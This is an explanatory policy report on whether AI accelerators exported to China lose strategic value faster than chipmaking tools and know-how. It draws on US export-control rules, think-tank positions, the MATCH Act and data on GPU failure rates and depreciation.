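# How quickly imported AI accelerators lose strategic value compared with chipmaking equipment and know-how

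## What is being compared, and what does it mean to reverse export relief?

Export controls are laws that forbid companies to sell certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence. The United States uses them to keep China from getting the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. Export relief is permission to sell something that the controls had blocked. A government may later want to reverse the relief by withdrawing that permission, and the cut-off is when the permission ends and new supplies stop. The buyer keeps what it already has, and how much that is worth some years later may depend on whether it is finished chips, chipmaking machines or the skill to run them.

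Reversal matters because governments grant export relief as part of bargains, which can break down. After a 2025 summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, President Trump said the US would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, suspended a rule that had extended them to affiliates of blacklisted firms. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless the agency extended it. Diplomacy can also delay new restrictions. Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back restrictions on one Nvidia customer to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump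 administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Others have proposed relief as an inducement to join international agreements on AI, but a country could join, receive the goods and then leave. One draft treaty treats chips and chipmaking tools differently.

### From wafer to accelerator

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies first made for video games. GPUs suit AI because their many small cores perform the same operation on different numbers at once. Nvidia dominates the market, and its H100, released in 2022, is a common unit for comparing computing capacity. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so it also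 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent for raw arithmetic.

A processor can multiply only the numbers that reach it, so an accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that send it data through a very wide connection. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. Memory has therefore become a tighter limit on what an accelerator can do, and a country that could make good processors but no HBM would still be short of accelerators.

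Factories called fabs make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, which build up layers of wires and switches by adding material, printing patterns and etching parts away. Workers then cut the wafer into separate chips, test them and package each processor with its memory. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, estimates that a new fab costs $10–20 billion and that equipment makes up 70–80% of that.

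In lithography, the printing step, a machine projects a master pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and the fineness of the image limits how small the switches can be. The industry calls each generation of chipmaking technology a process node and names it by a nominal size, such as 7 nanometres. A smaller node packs more switches into the same area, which generally means more arithmetic per chip and per watt.

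The two relevant kinds of lithography are DUV immersion, an older method that shines deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water, and EUV, which uses extreme ultraviolet light with a much shorter wavelength. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells EUV machines, at up to nearly $400 million each. According to IAPS, ASML spent €6 billion and 17 years on research and development to bring EUV to market. A fab without EUV can still make finer features by multi-patterning, which means printing one layer in several exposures. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the ones before it, so the fab gets fewer good chips from the same equipment.

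Know-how is the written and unwritten knowledge needed to design chips and run a fab at good yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. The written part includes chip designs and the settings for each process step. The unwritten part is what experienced engineers know about why a batch went wrong and which of several hundred steps to suspect. Teams with the same machines can get very different yields if their know-how differs. If a wafer holds 60 large processors, an 80% yield leaves 48 to sell, while a 30% yield leaves 18.

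### What a cut-off leaves behind

Imported accelerators are a stock that imports no longer add to after the cut-off. The recipient can only run the chips it has until they fail or are no longer worth the cost of running. Imported tools provide the capacity to keep making new accelerators after the cut-off, for as long as the fab can get spare parts, repairs and materials. Know-how is the skill to expand that capacity by raising the yield, building another fab, or designing tools to replace the imported ones.

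A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose one country imports 500,000 accelerators and another imports the tools for a fab that makes 100,000 a year. At the cut-off, the first country is far ahead. After five years, the second has made as many as the first bought, its chips are newer on average, and it is still making them. It would catch up sooner if its engineers learned to double the fab's output, but if the tools broke down in the second year for lack of parts, it would never catch up.

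In practice, the three overlap. A toolmaker's engineers install the machines and train the people who run them, so export relief for tools usually transfers some know-how too. Spare parts are a stock, but they also keep production capacity running. Accelerators can help design chips, so even a stock of them could be a source of know-how.

What a policymaker needs to know is the residual advantage: what the recipient can do some years after the cut-off that it could not have done without the relief. For computing capacity one can write it as a subtraction,

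R(t) = W(t) − N(t),

where W(t) is the capacity the recipient has t years after the cut-off and N(t) is the capacity it would have had by then if the relief had never happened. The second term is the hard one, since nobody can observe it. It is also the one people tend to leave out, either by counting the chips that arrived or by comparing the recipient before the relief with the recipient after.

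Both shortcuts can give badly wrong answers. Suppose a country imported 500,000 H100-equivalents, of which 400,000 still run four years after the cut-off. Its own chipmakers have added a million in the meantime, so it has 1.4 million in all. Suppose also that without the imports, its AI companies would have ordered from those chipmakers, which would have used the money to grow faster and would have added 1.2 million. The residual advantage is then 200,000, half of the imported stock that still works. If the imports held back the domestic industry even more, the advantage could be negative. But if AI companies used the imported chips to earn money and invested it in domestic fabs, the advantage is larger than the surviving stock.

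For China, every part of that calculation is in dispute. IAPS expects China to make only 1–2% as many AI chips in 2026 as US companies do. With so low a baseline, almost any large shipment is a real gain at first, and how long the gain lasts depends on how fast Chinese production grows. The baseline must also include whatever Chinese companies would have smuggled in or rented abroad. China's government seems to take the displacement effect seriously, since it has limited imports of the H200 to reduce dependence on US technology even though its own companies are short of computing power. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has made a similar argument about tools, saying that tighter US limits would speed up Chinese development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, in the Chinese state-owned Global Times). Dassen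 has an interest in that conclusion, as ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China.

### Four meanings of "losing value"

People who say that accelerators lose their value quickly may have any of four things in mind, and the four run at different speeds.

Physical failure is the simplest way for a stock of imported accelerators to lose value. When a chip or its memory breaks, the stock shrinks by one. Events elsewhere in the world affect this only through the supply of spare parts and repairs.

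Market price is what a buyer would pay for a used chip or for an hour of its time. It falls, sometimes by a lot, when newer chips do the same work with less electricity and space, even if the old chip still runs as fast as it did when new. Price is a good guide to what a profit-seeking owner will do, but a worse one for a government that cannot buy the newer chips, because the old chip may be worth far more to that government than its market price.

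The imported chips' share of world computing capacity falls even if every chip survives, because everyone else keeps buying. A stock that makes up 4% of world capacity when exports are cut off makes up 1% after world capacity doubles twice. This meaning fits a race, where the recipient's position depends on how much computing capacity its rivals have.

Ability to do a given task is another measure, and how quickly it declines depends on how the task is defined. If the task is fixed, such as running a particular model that can find flaws in software, the old chips remain as good at it no matter what other countries buy, and better software may make them more capable than when they arrived. If the task is to train a model among the largest of its day, the computing required keeps growing. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of large-scale AI models doubles every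 6 to 10 months, so a fixed stock of chips would become too small for the task long before it wore out. Many military and criminal uses lie in between. An attack on a computer network may need only a fixed amount of computing, but it gets harder if the defenders have better models.

The same four meanings apply to chipmaking tools. A ten-year-old lithography machine may have a low resale price and be far less advanced than the newest model, but still print as many wafers a day as it did when new.

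### US policy in December 2026

The January 2026 relief covered only finished chips. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications to sell advanced accelerators to China under a presumption of denial, which in practice meant refusal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second and total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200's TPP is about 15,800.

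The conditions are strict on paper. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped for use in the United States. The exporter must certify that no American customer will wait longer as a result, an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The presumption of denial still applies to chips above the ceilings and to sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. Even so, Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change cuts the performance gap between the best chips the controls block and the best China may buy from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

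It is unclear how many AI chips China has gained. On 19 November Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that are normally confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nvidia received permission to sell 75,000 each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD to sell the same number to a subsidiary of ByteDance and another of Tencent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). BIS had marked the transactions "Approved, not shipped", but the tables are dated 11 May and don't show whether any chips shipped later.

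Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. She added that Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its sales forecast, but did not say why or for how long. Reuters had reported earlier that month that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports to the mainland, and that several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Most of the Hong Kong chips must belong to some other quarter or not yet count as sales, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 sells for. If the reports are right, the stock in use on the mainland as a result of the relief may be in the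 tens of thousands. Reversing the relief today would probably come too late to stop the chips in Hong Kong, which US export law treats as part of China. The Chinese government is keeping those chips out of Chinese data centres.

Washington has meanwhile tightened its rules on chips outside China. Chinese companies can rent accelerators in data centres abroad without importing any, and a rule that BIS filed on 16 November is meant to stop them from avoiding the controls this way (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100-equivalents) to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,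 Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, except for sales to American-owned customers, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere.

BIS has less control over chips once it has allowed their export. BIS (2026) guidance issued on 31 May did not require data centres acting in good faith to stop using the chips they had. The November rule goes further by requiring operators that already serve such companies above the threshold to obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". That threat applies to future purchases, so an operator that expects to buy no more American chips has much less to fear from it.

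Controls on chipmaking tools are older and, for the most advanced machines, close to complete. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of EUV machines to China, and ASML has never shipped one there. BIS also requires licences for other advanced equipment, for any equipment going to blacklisted buyers such as Huawei, and for machines it suspects will make advanced AI chips. It claims authority over foreign-made tools that depend on US technology, and Japan and the Netherlands run their own controls. The large gap is in immersion DUV, where China is still allowed to import older but highly capable models. IAPS describes how Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to get machines it could not buy under its own name. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would restrict immersion DUV systems and the servicing of machines already in China.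 EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) reported that the Dutch government was resisting the bill in late November, and The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026) reported that the European Union had sided with the Dutch by 5 December.

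## Who thinks finished chips are safer to release than tools, and why?

US controls are looser for accelerators than for the most advanced chipmaking tools. One argument for treating the two differently concerns how long each stays useful:

1. Accelerators lose most of their value within a few years.
2. Chipmaking tools keep producing new chips for many years.
3. Nobody can take back know-how once someone else has learned it.
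4. Therefore, a government that may want to reverse its export relief takes the least risk by releasing finished chips.

The conclusion depends on three other assumptions. First, the buyer must gain little that outlasts the chips, such as valuable models trained on them or better chips designed with them. Second, buying chips must teach the buyer little about making them. Third, the buyer must be unable to make enough chips of its own, because otherwise ending the supply wouldn't hurt it much.

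Hardly anyone has made this whole argument. Most people who rank tools above chips rely on only part of it, and several oppose releasing chips at all.

### The Cold War case for guarding know-how

In the mid-1970s, as détente was opening up trade with the Soviet bloc, the US Defense Department asked a task force of the Defense Science Board, its panel of outside technical advisers, what American companies should not sell there. J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired the task force. Its report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy report. Four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices, which include computer chips. Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the solid-state devices subcommittee.

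All four subcommittees concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered far more than anything else a company could export. They ranked 17 ways of passing technology to another country. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, came first, followed by licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures, continuing technical exchanges and training. Manufacturing equipment came sixth if the seller supplied know-how with it and eleventh if not. Sales of products without operating and maintenance data came fourteenth, ahead of only undocumented proposals, commercial literature and trade exhibits. The task force admitted that the ranking was "obviously arbitrary", but it thought the close agreement between the subcommittees was significant.

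Items rank higher on the list the more actively the seller teaches the buyer. A buyer asks for some information, applies it, runs into a new problem and asks again, and this can go on for several years until the buyer has mastered the technology. A finished product doesn't provide this continuing help. The subcommittees found that taking a product apart rarely revealed how its maker currently designed and manufactured it. Even the know-how in the manuals for a complex product such as a computer was usually out of date, because it came from when the product was being developed.

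The task force treated equipment as a special case. It was most worried about what it called keystone equipment, a machine that completes a production line and lets the factory make full use of everything else on it. If the other machines are general-purpose, this one determines whether the factory can make a strategic product. A buyer doesn't learn from the machine alone how to design the product or run the whole process, but if the country already has a technical base, the machine may be the only way to expand production quickly. An immersion lithography machine in a Chinese fab nearly fits this description.

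Bucy's task force is the main source of the claim that nobody can take know-how back. It called the release of know-how irreversible, since the recipient could use it for anything and build on it. But know-how can lose value even while the recipient still has it. The task force measured its value by lead time, or how far one country is ahead of another, and called lead time "extremely perishable". If two countries are both making small, steady improvements, the one behind will narrow the gap with or without export controls, partly because knowledge spreads. Selling know-how to that country early then saves it some years. The task force wanted to withhold every key element only for conceptual breakthroughs, which a country might not reach by small steps even after many years.

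The recipient never forgets what it learned, but its residual advantage shrinks as it approaches the date when it would have worked out the same thing alone. The premise about know-how is therefore weaker than it sounds. The advantage could last longer if, as the task force also claims, each gain in competence makes the next one easier.

The task force thought products were safe to sell because they taught the buyer little, not because they wore out. It wanted officials to judge a product by what the buyer could do with it, regardless of what the buyer promised, and to keep controls on the few products with direct military significance. An accelerator could easily fail that test, since the same chip can recommend films or help design weapons.

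The task force's 1976 report ranked products near the bottom, but it also gave reasons not to treat computers as harmless. Sellers of large computers to communist countries had to keep staff on site and file detailed monthly accounts of how the customer used the machine. The task force doubted that anyone could be sure of detecting misuse this way, and it noted that the seller had little reason to report a good customer. It would presumably have had similar doubts about the 2026 rule that makes Chinese buyers of the H200 screen their remote users. It also thought that, whatever the safeguards, a large computer installation produced programmers and technicians whom the government could later move to military work.

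All this rested on the judgement of experienced people, not a count of what Soviet factories had learned from particular sales. Company executives held most of the seats on the subcommittees. The ranking suited them because it would have let them sell more products while stopping competitors from selling methods the executives considered their own.

Congress took up the approach in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which required the Defense Department to list militarily critical technologies, with emphasis on the three categories the task force had recommended: arrays of design and manufacturing know-how, keystone equipment, and goods that come with sophisticated know-how for operating or maintaining them. In a follow-up article, *Strategic technology transfer to the Soviet Union*, Texas Instruments had gone further and defined technology as the know-how required to make products, which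 excluded the products themselves.

### A treaty member that leaves

The same ranking appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is a non-profit that thinks superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, could cause human extinction if built with anything like today's methods. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building superintelligence until they know how to do so safely. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Members would have to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility, and the coalition would track new chips as they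 left the factory.

Article VI of the draft presumes approval when one member sells AI chips to another, but not when it sells chipmaking tools. The worry is that a member could use the agreement to build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

Monitoring explains most of the difference. If a member with only imported chips withdraws, the others know roughly how many chips it has and where they were, but a member with its own fabs can go on to make chips that nobody has counted.

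The ageing of chips, on the other hand, gives the treaty very little protection, because its limit on training is a fixed number. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If 1,000 of them run at 40% of that speed, the time they need to reach the limit is

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. The largest group allowed outside a monitored facility, 16 chips, would need five years. A departing member with a few thousand old accelerators could therefore break the limit within weeks, and the age of the chips would make no difference as long as they ran. Scher and colleagues also expect better algorithms and data to make a training run of a given size more capable each year. On that view an old stock of chips becomes more dangerous with time, and the coalition would have to rely on sanctions or on disrupting the project directly.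 The draft supports holding back tools, but it is a poor precedent for the idea that chips are safe because they age.

### Would any of today's advocates release the chips?

Of four prominent positions in the current US debate, only the one held by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, combines looser controls on chips with firm controls on tools. In *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (May 2025), ITIF objected to restrictions on the H20, a weaker accelerator that Nvidia designed for China. It wrote that "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish" and praised the Biden administration for getting Japan and the Netherlands to restrict advanced tools.

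ITIF recommends something close to this argument's conclusion, which is to sell chips to China but control tools. Its reasons could hold even if lithography machines wore out as fast as accelerators. It thinks American companies need revenue from China to develop their next products, and that blocking sales hands the Chinese market to Huawei. It favours controls on tools because a few allied countries acting together can slow the whole Chinese industry. It calls tools a chokepoint only in the near term and expects that China may get around some of the barriers.

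The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, would restrict both finished chips and tools. It wrote *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) when the US government was considering whether to allow sales of the B30A, a reduced version of a chip from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper. IFP estimated that American buyers would get 31 times as much new AI computing capacity as Chinese buyers in 2026 if no American chips reached China, but less than 4 times as much if the government approved the B30A.

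That comparison overstates the ban's effect, because the figure of 31 assumes no smuggling. When IFP assumed that smugglers would take about 4% of American output, its estimate for 2024, the advantage under a ban fell to 11.7. In its mildest scenario for B30A sales, the advantage was 4.0. That is still a large drop for a single year, and it explains why IFP doesn't regard chips as the safe thing to release.

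IFP argues that controls on chips protect the American lead in the short term, while controls on tools and HBM protect it in the long term. It bases this on China's low current output, which it puts at the equivalent of about 630,000 H100s in 2026, against 26 million for American companies. Imported chips would add to China's computing capacity immediately, while imported tools would take longer to have an effect but would then raise Chinese production year after year.

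IFP makes assumptions about how long chips last but has no measurements. When it estimated the world's stock of Nvidia chips, it didn't subtract those that had reached the end of their lives, because it judged that doing so would change the results by only a small percentage. That seems reasonable for a short period of very fast growth. IFP expected the stock to grow from the equivalent of 1.02 million B300s, Nvidia's top Blackwell chip, at the end of 2024 to 7.68 million at the end of 2026. If so, a country that bought a batch of chips at the end of 2024 and nothing afterwards would have lost 87% of its share of the total in two years, even if every chip still worked. These figures support the premise about chips better than anything the other three advocates provide, although IFP doesn't use them for that purpose, and they measure share of the world's capacity, not what the batch can do.

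Janet Egan and Michelle Nie make the argument about lifespans most directly in *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. They write that chips degrade, overheat or become obsolete and need replacing every few years, so even successful smuggling brings China only a temporary gain. They argue that restricting tools gives the United States more lasting leverage because it limits what China can produce for years to come.

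Egan and Nie don't say how many chips fail in a year, when owners retire them or how long a lithography machine works. They also treat broken chips and old chips as much the same, though the difference matters a great deal to a buyer that can't get newer ones. They still want strong controls on both chips and tools, partly for the sake of alliances. Washington is asking Dutch and Japanese toolmakers to give up sales in China while it allows American companies to sell chips there, and CNAS thinks the allies are unlikely to accept this unless the United States tightens its chip controls too.

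### Tools as the basis of chip controls

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, has a different reason for putting tools first. In *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), his testimony to a House subcommittee, he argued that the United States can control China's access to advanced chips only as long as China can't make them, so controls on chips would stop mattering if controls on tools failed.

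This is a better reason than lifespans for treating chips and tools differently, because it would hold even if both aged at the same speed. Suppose the United States sells both for five years and then stops. If the tools have allowed China to make its own chips, ending the chip sales achieves little. Relaxing chip controls is therefore easier to reverse if the controls on tools have stayed in place.

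McGuire has evidence that China is buying a lot of tools and would struggle to replace them. Chinese companies bought 90 of ASML's immersion DUV machines in 2024, 70% of the total, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. A fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no better than the 90-nanometre node, which dates from 2004. McGuire also quotes ASML's chief executive, who says China is 10 to 15 years from making anything like the company's most advanced machines. IFP cites an analyst who doubts that China will make much progress with its own immersion machines in the next ten years.

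These figures cover how long China would go on needing imported machines, not how long each machine would keep working. If a Chinese fab can't get a domestic replacement for ten years, an imported machine that runs for twenty is worth much more than one that stops after two years without spare parts.

McGuire himself told the subcommittee that China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML's servicing, though he gave no source. Egan and Nie report the same view from experts they don't name. If this view is right, the premise that tools keep producing for many years holds only while the toolmaker's engineers keep servicing them. A government that had allowed tool sales could then undo much of the benefit to China by stopping the servicing. That might work better than ending chip sales, which wouldn't affect chips already delivered. But if Chinese engineers can maintain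 the machines themselves, tools are as hard to take back as the argument assumes, and a ban on servicing would achieve little.

McGuire and CNAS could both be partly right, for example if the machines last for decades with servicing but decline over several years without it. Neither gives a figure for either case, so their testimony and essay don't show how reversible the sale of a tool is.

Using servicing as leverage also has a drawback. A government must allow servicing before it can withdraw it, and in the meantime visiting engineers pass on what they know. McGuire notes that allied companies keep staff on site at advanced Chinese fabs, including those of Huawei and of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, where they help maintain and upgrade production. Egan and Nie add that Chinese engineers learn from this work and use it to build local expertise. Bucy's task force put this kind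 of repeated, active contact at the top of its list. While the United States holds this leverage in reserve, China may therefore learn to do without the servicing.

### The MATCH Act

McGuire wants to stop allied companies from servicing restricted tools in China, as the United States has already done with its own companies. This is difficult for foreign machines because the United States exempted 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, when it extended its controls to foreign-made tools in 2024.

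The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act), which CNAS supports, would close much of that gap. As introduced in both houses of Congress on 2 April 2026, it would have banned the sale and servicing of important tools, including immersion DUV machines, for the advanced fabs of SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese chipmakers. Fabs in China that American or allied companies control could still receive them. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their rules with it, after which the Commerce Secretary would have to impose American rules on those countries' companies, unless a national security waiver allowed more time for talks.

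The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). By July its supporters expected to attach it to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) also covers his support for the bill and two others. On 4 December congressional leaders were about to release the combined defence package, which neither chamber had yet passed.

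By then, negotiators had weakened the part of the bill that matters most to whether tool sales can be reversed. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that ASML and similar companies would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, whereas the original bill would have banned servicing outright. An administration could therefore let servicing continue and threaten to stop it later, but Chinese chipmakers would keep learning from it in the meantime.

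The MATCH Act would make tool controls harder to bargain away. An administration can now change them as it likes, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes controls written into law as close to permanent. Another bill in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class accelerators to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The H200 would remain available case by case. Congress would thus set a minimum period for its ban on the best chips and a near-permanent rule for tools, which is roughly how someone would write the law if they believed that chips lose strategic value faster than tools.

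## How long does an accelerator keep working and earning money?

An accelerator's working life can end because it breaks or because its owner finds a better use for the electricity and space. Egan and Nie gave both as reasons chips need replacing every few years. A buyer that can't get new chips still loses the ones that break, but it has much less reason to switch off the rest.

### How many chips break

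One of the few public counts of failed accelerators comes from Delta, a University of Illinois computing cluster used by researchers across the United States. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta's 448 A100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip before the H100, for 895 days from October 2022 to March 2025, and its 608 H100s for the last 146 days of that period. The system logs recorded nearly 15,000 serious errors on the A100s and about 1,800 on the H100s, but the operators replaced only six chips. Four were A100s that wouldn't start up, and two were H100s with memory faults.

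Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, turned these counts into yearly replacement rates of 0.36% for A100s and 0.82% for H100s. The study supports both figures:

4 ÷ (448 × 895/365) ≈ 0.36% a year

2 ÷ (608 × 146/365) ≈ 0.82% a year

But there were so few replacements that chance could have changed either rate a lot. The 95% range is about 0.1% to 0.9% for A100s and about 0.1% to 3% for H100s, so the data can't establish that H100s fail sooner.

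There are also reasons to expect more failures elsewhere. Delta's chips were busy only 41–51% of the time, and water cooling kept them at around 40°C. Its H100s come in a package with an Nvidia central processor, so they may not fail at the same rate as H100s in ordinary servers. The count also leaves out the testing period, when operators remove defective chips. An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), covers that period for Delta's older GPUs. One kind of serious memory error affected six of 848 chips and another affected four, mostly during testing, and the operators probably replaced those chips. An importer would also lose some chips this way, mostly soon after delivery.

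Electronics often follow a "bathtub curve", with many failures at first, few in the middle and more again as parts wear out. Cui and colleagues found no clear trend in the error rate once Delta was in normal operation. It therefore showed no sign of wear after two and a half years, but they couldn't tell when wear would start.

Older supercomputers give some idea of how long accelerators last. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke looked at the GPUs in Titan, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. In the best-cooled section, over 95% still worked after three years. After six years, over 90% of those at the bottom of that section, nearest the cold air, still worked, but only a little over 60% of those at the top did. Oak Ridge later ran 27,756 Nvidia V100s for five and a half years at over 80% utilisation. According to Zeoli, only 0.4% of them ever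 had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can't correct by itself.

Titan's chips were a much older design, so their survival rates may not apply to an H200. But those rates do suggest that cooling strongly affects how long chips last, and an owner can improve cooling after a cut-off.

### Why 9% a year is the wrong failure rate

A much higher figure of 9% a year comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faulty GPU memory caused 72. In 2024 Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, scaled these up to a year:

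(148 + 72) ÷ (16,384 × 54/365) ≈ 9% a year

Shilov treated the result as the share of chips that fail and estimated that about 27% would fail within three years. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) also gives 9% as the failure rate of modern data-centre GPUs.

But the 220 events are interruptions to training, and most don't permanently disable a chip. In a large training run, the GPUs exchange results at every step, so a fault in one can stop the whole job. Engineers then restart from the last saved copy of the model. A chip that causes three interruptions before engineers identify it is counted three times.

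Many memory faults can also be repaired. An H100 has spare rows of memory, and after an uncorrectable error it can replace the faulty row with a spare at the next reset. If that fails, it can stop the affected program and block off the bad area. Cui and colleagues found that these measures dealt with 92% of uncorrectable memory errors on Delta's H100s. Memory is still the H100's weak point. Delta's H100s have 2.4 times as much memory as its A100s but the same 512 spare rows, and they had eight failed row replacements while the A100s had none. The H200 has even more memory, so it might do somewhat worse.

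Data from newer clusters show that counting interruptions is a misleading way to estimate failure rates. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 Nvidia B200s, which are Blackwell chips, over 55 days. Nvidia's error codes identified ten GPU faults, which Shilov's method would convert to a failure rate of 13% a year. But the standard remedy for all ten was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. In a training run on 32,000 GPUs, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to only seven servers, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026).

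Even if 9% of chips failed each year, 62% of a stock would still be working after five years. At Delta's failure rate for H100s, 96% would still be working, or 86% at the top of the range for that rate. Unless wear sets in early, most imported accelerators will still be working five years after a cut-off.

### Where "one to three years" comes from

Shilov's article also spread the claim that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years. The claim came from a post in which Tech Fund, an anonymous technology investor, quoted an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The architect thought a GPU under constant heavy use would last three years at most. Shilov couldn't verify the architect's identity but found the claim plausible because a modern chip gives off 700 watts of heat or more.

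Goedecke traced the quotation to what looked like an interview by Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions. Tegus would probably have checked the architect's job, but people in these interviews have a reason to sound confident about things they haven't measured. The architect gave no failure data. The claim is still circulating, and Sayers (2026) repeated it in August in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*.

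Alphabet's head of infrastructure later contradicted the anonymous guess. According to Zeoli, the executive said in October 2025 that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, Google's own accelerators, were running at full utilisation. Goedecke reports that the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips last a long time, but public statements by senior executives about their own machines are still better evidence than an anonymous guess.

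### Accounting lives and Burry's charge

When a company buys an accelerator for $40,000, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip. The share it deducts from each year's profit is called depreciation. Over six years the charge is $6,667 a year, and over three years it is $13,333. The total is the same, but the longer schedule makes profits look higher while the company is still buying a lot of chips.

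According to theCUBE Research, the three largest cloud companies write off their servers over six years and will probably move towards five. *GPU Useful Life*, an unsigned research page, reports that Amazon had already shortened its period from six years to five in January 2025 because AI technology was changing faster. At about the same time, Meta lengthened its period from five years to five and a half, which cut its charges by $2.9 billion.

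In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, accused the big technology companies of using depreciation schedules that were too long. He called this "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" and estimated that it would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). The complaint was that companies spread the cost over five or six years while Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about every year. Sceptics usually say about three years would be right.

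Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, replied that A100s sold six years earlier were still running at full utilisation. CoreWeave rents out Nvidia chips, and its chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, a customer immediately rented them at 95% of the original price. According to Fortune, analysts at Alpine Macro argued that software written for new chips often speeds up old ones too.

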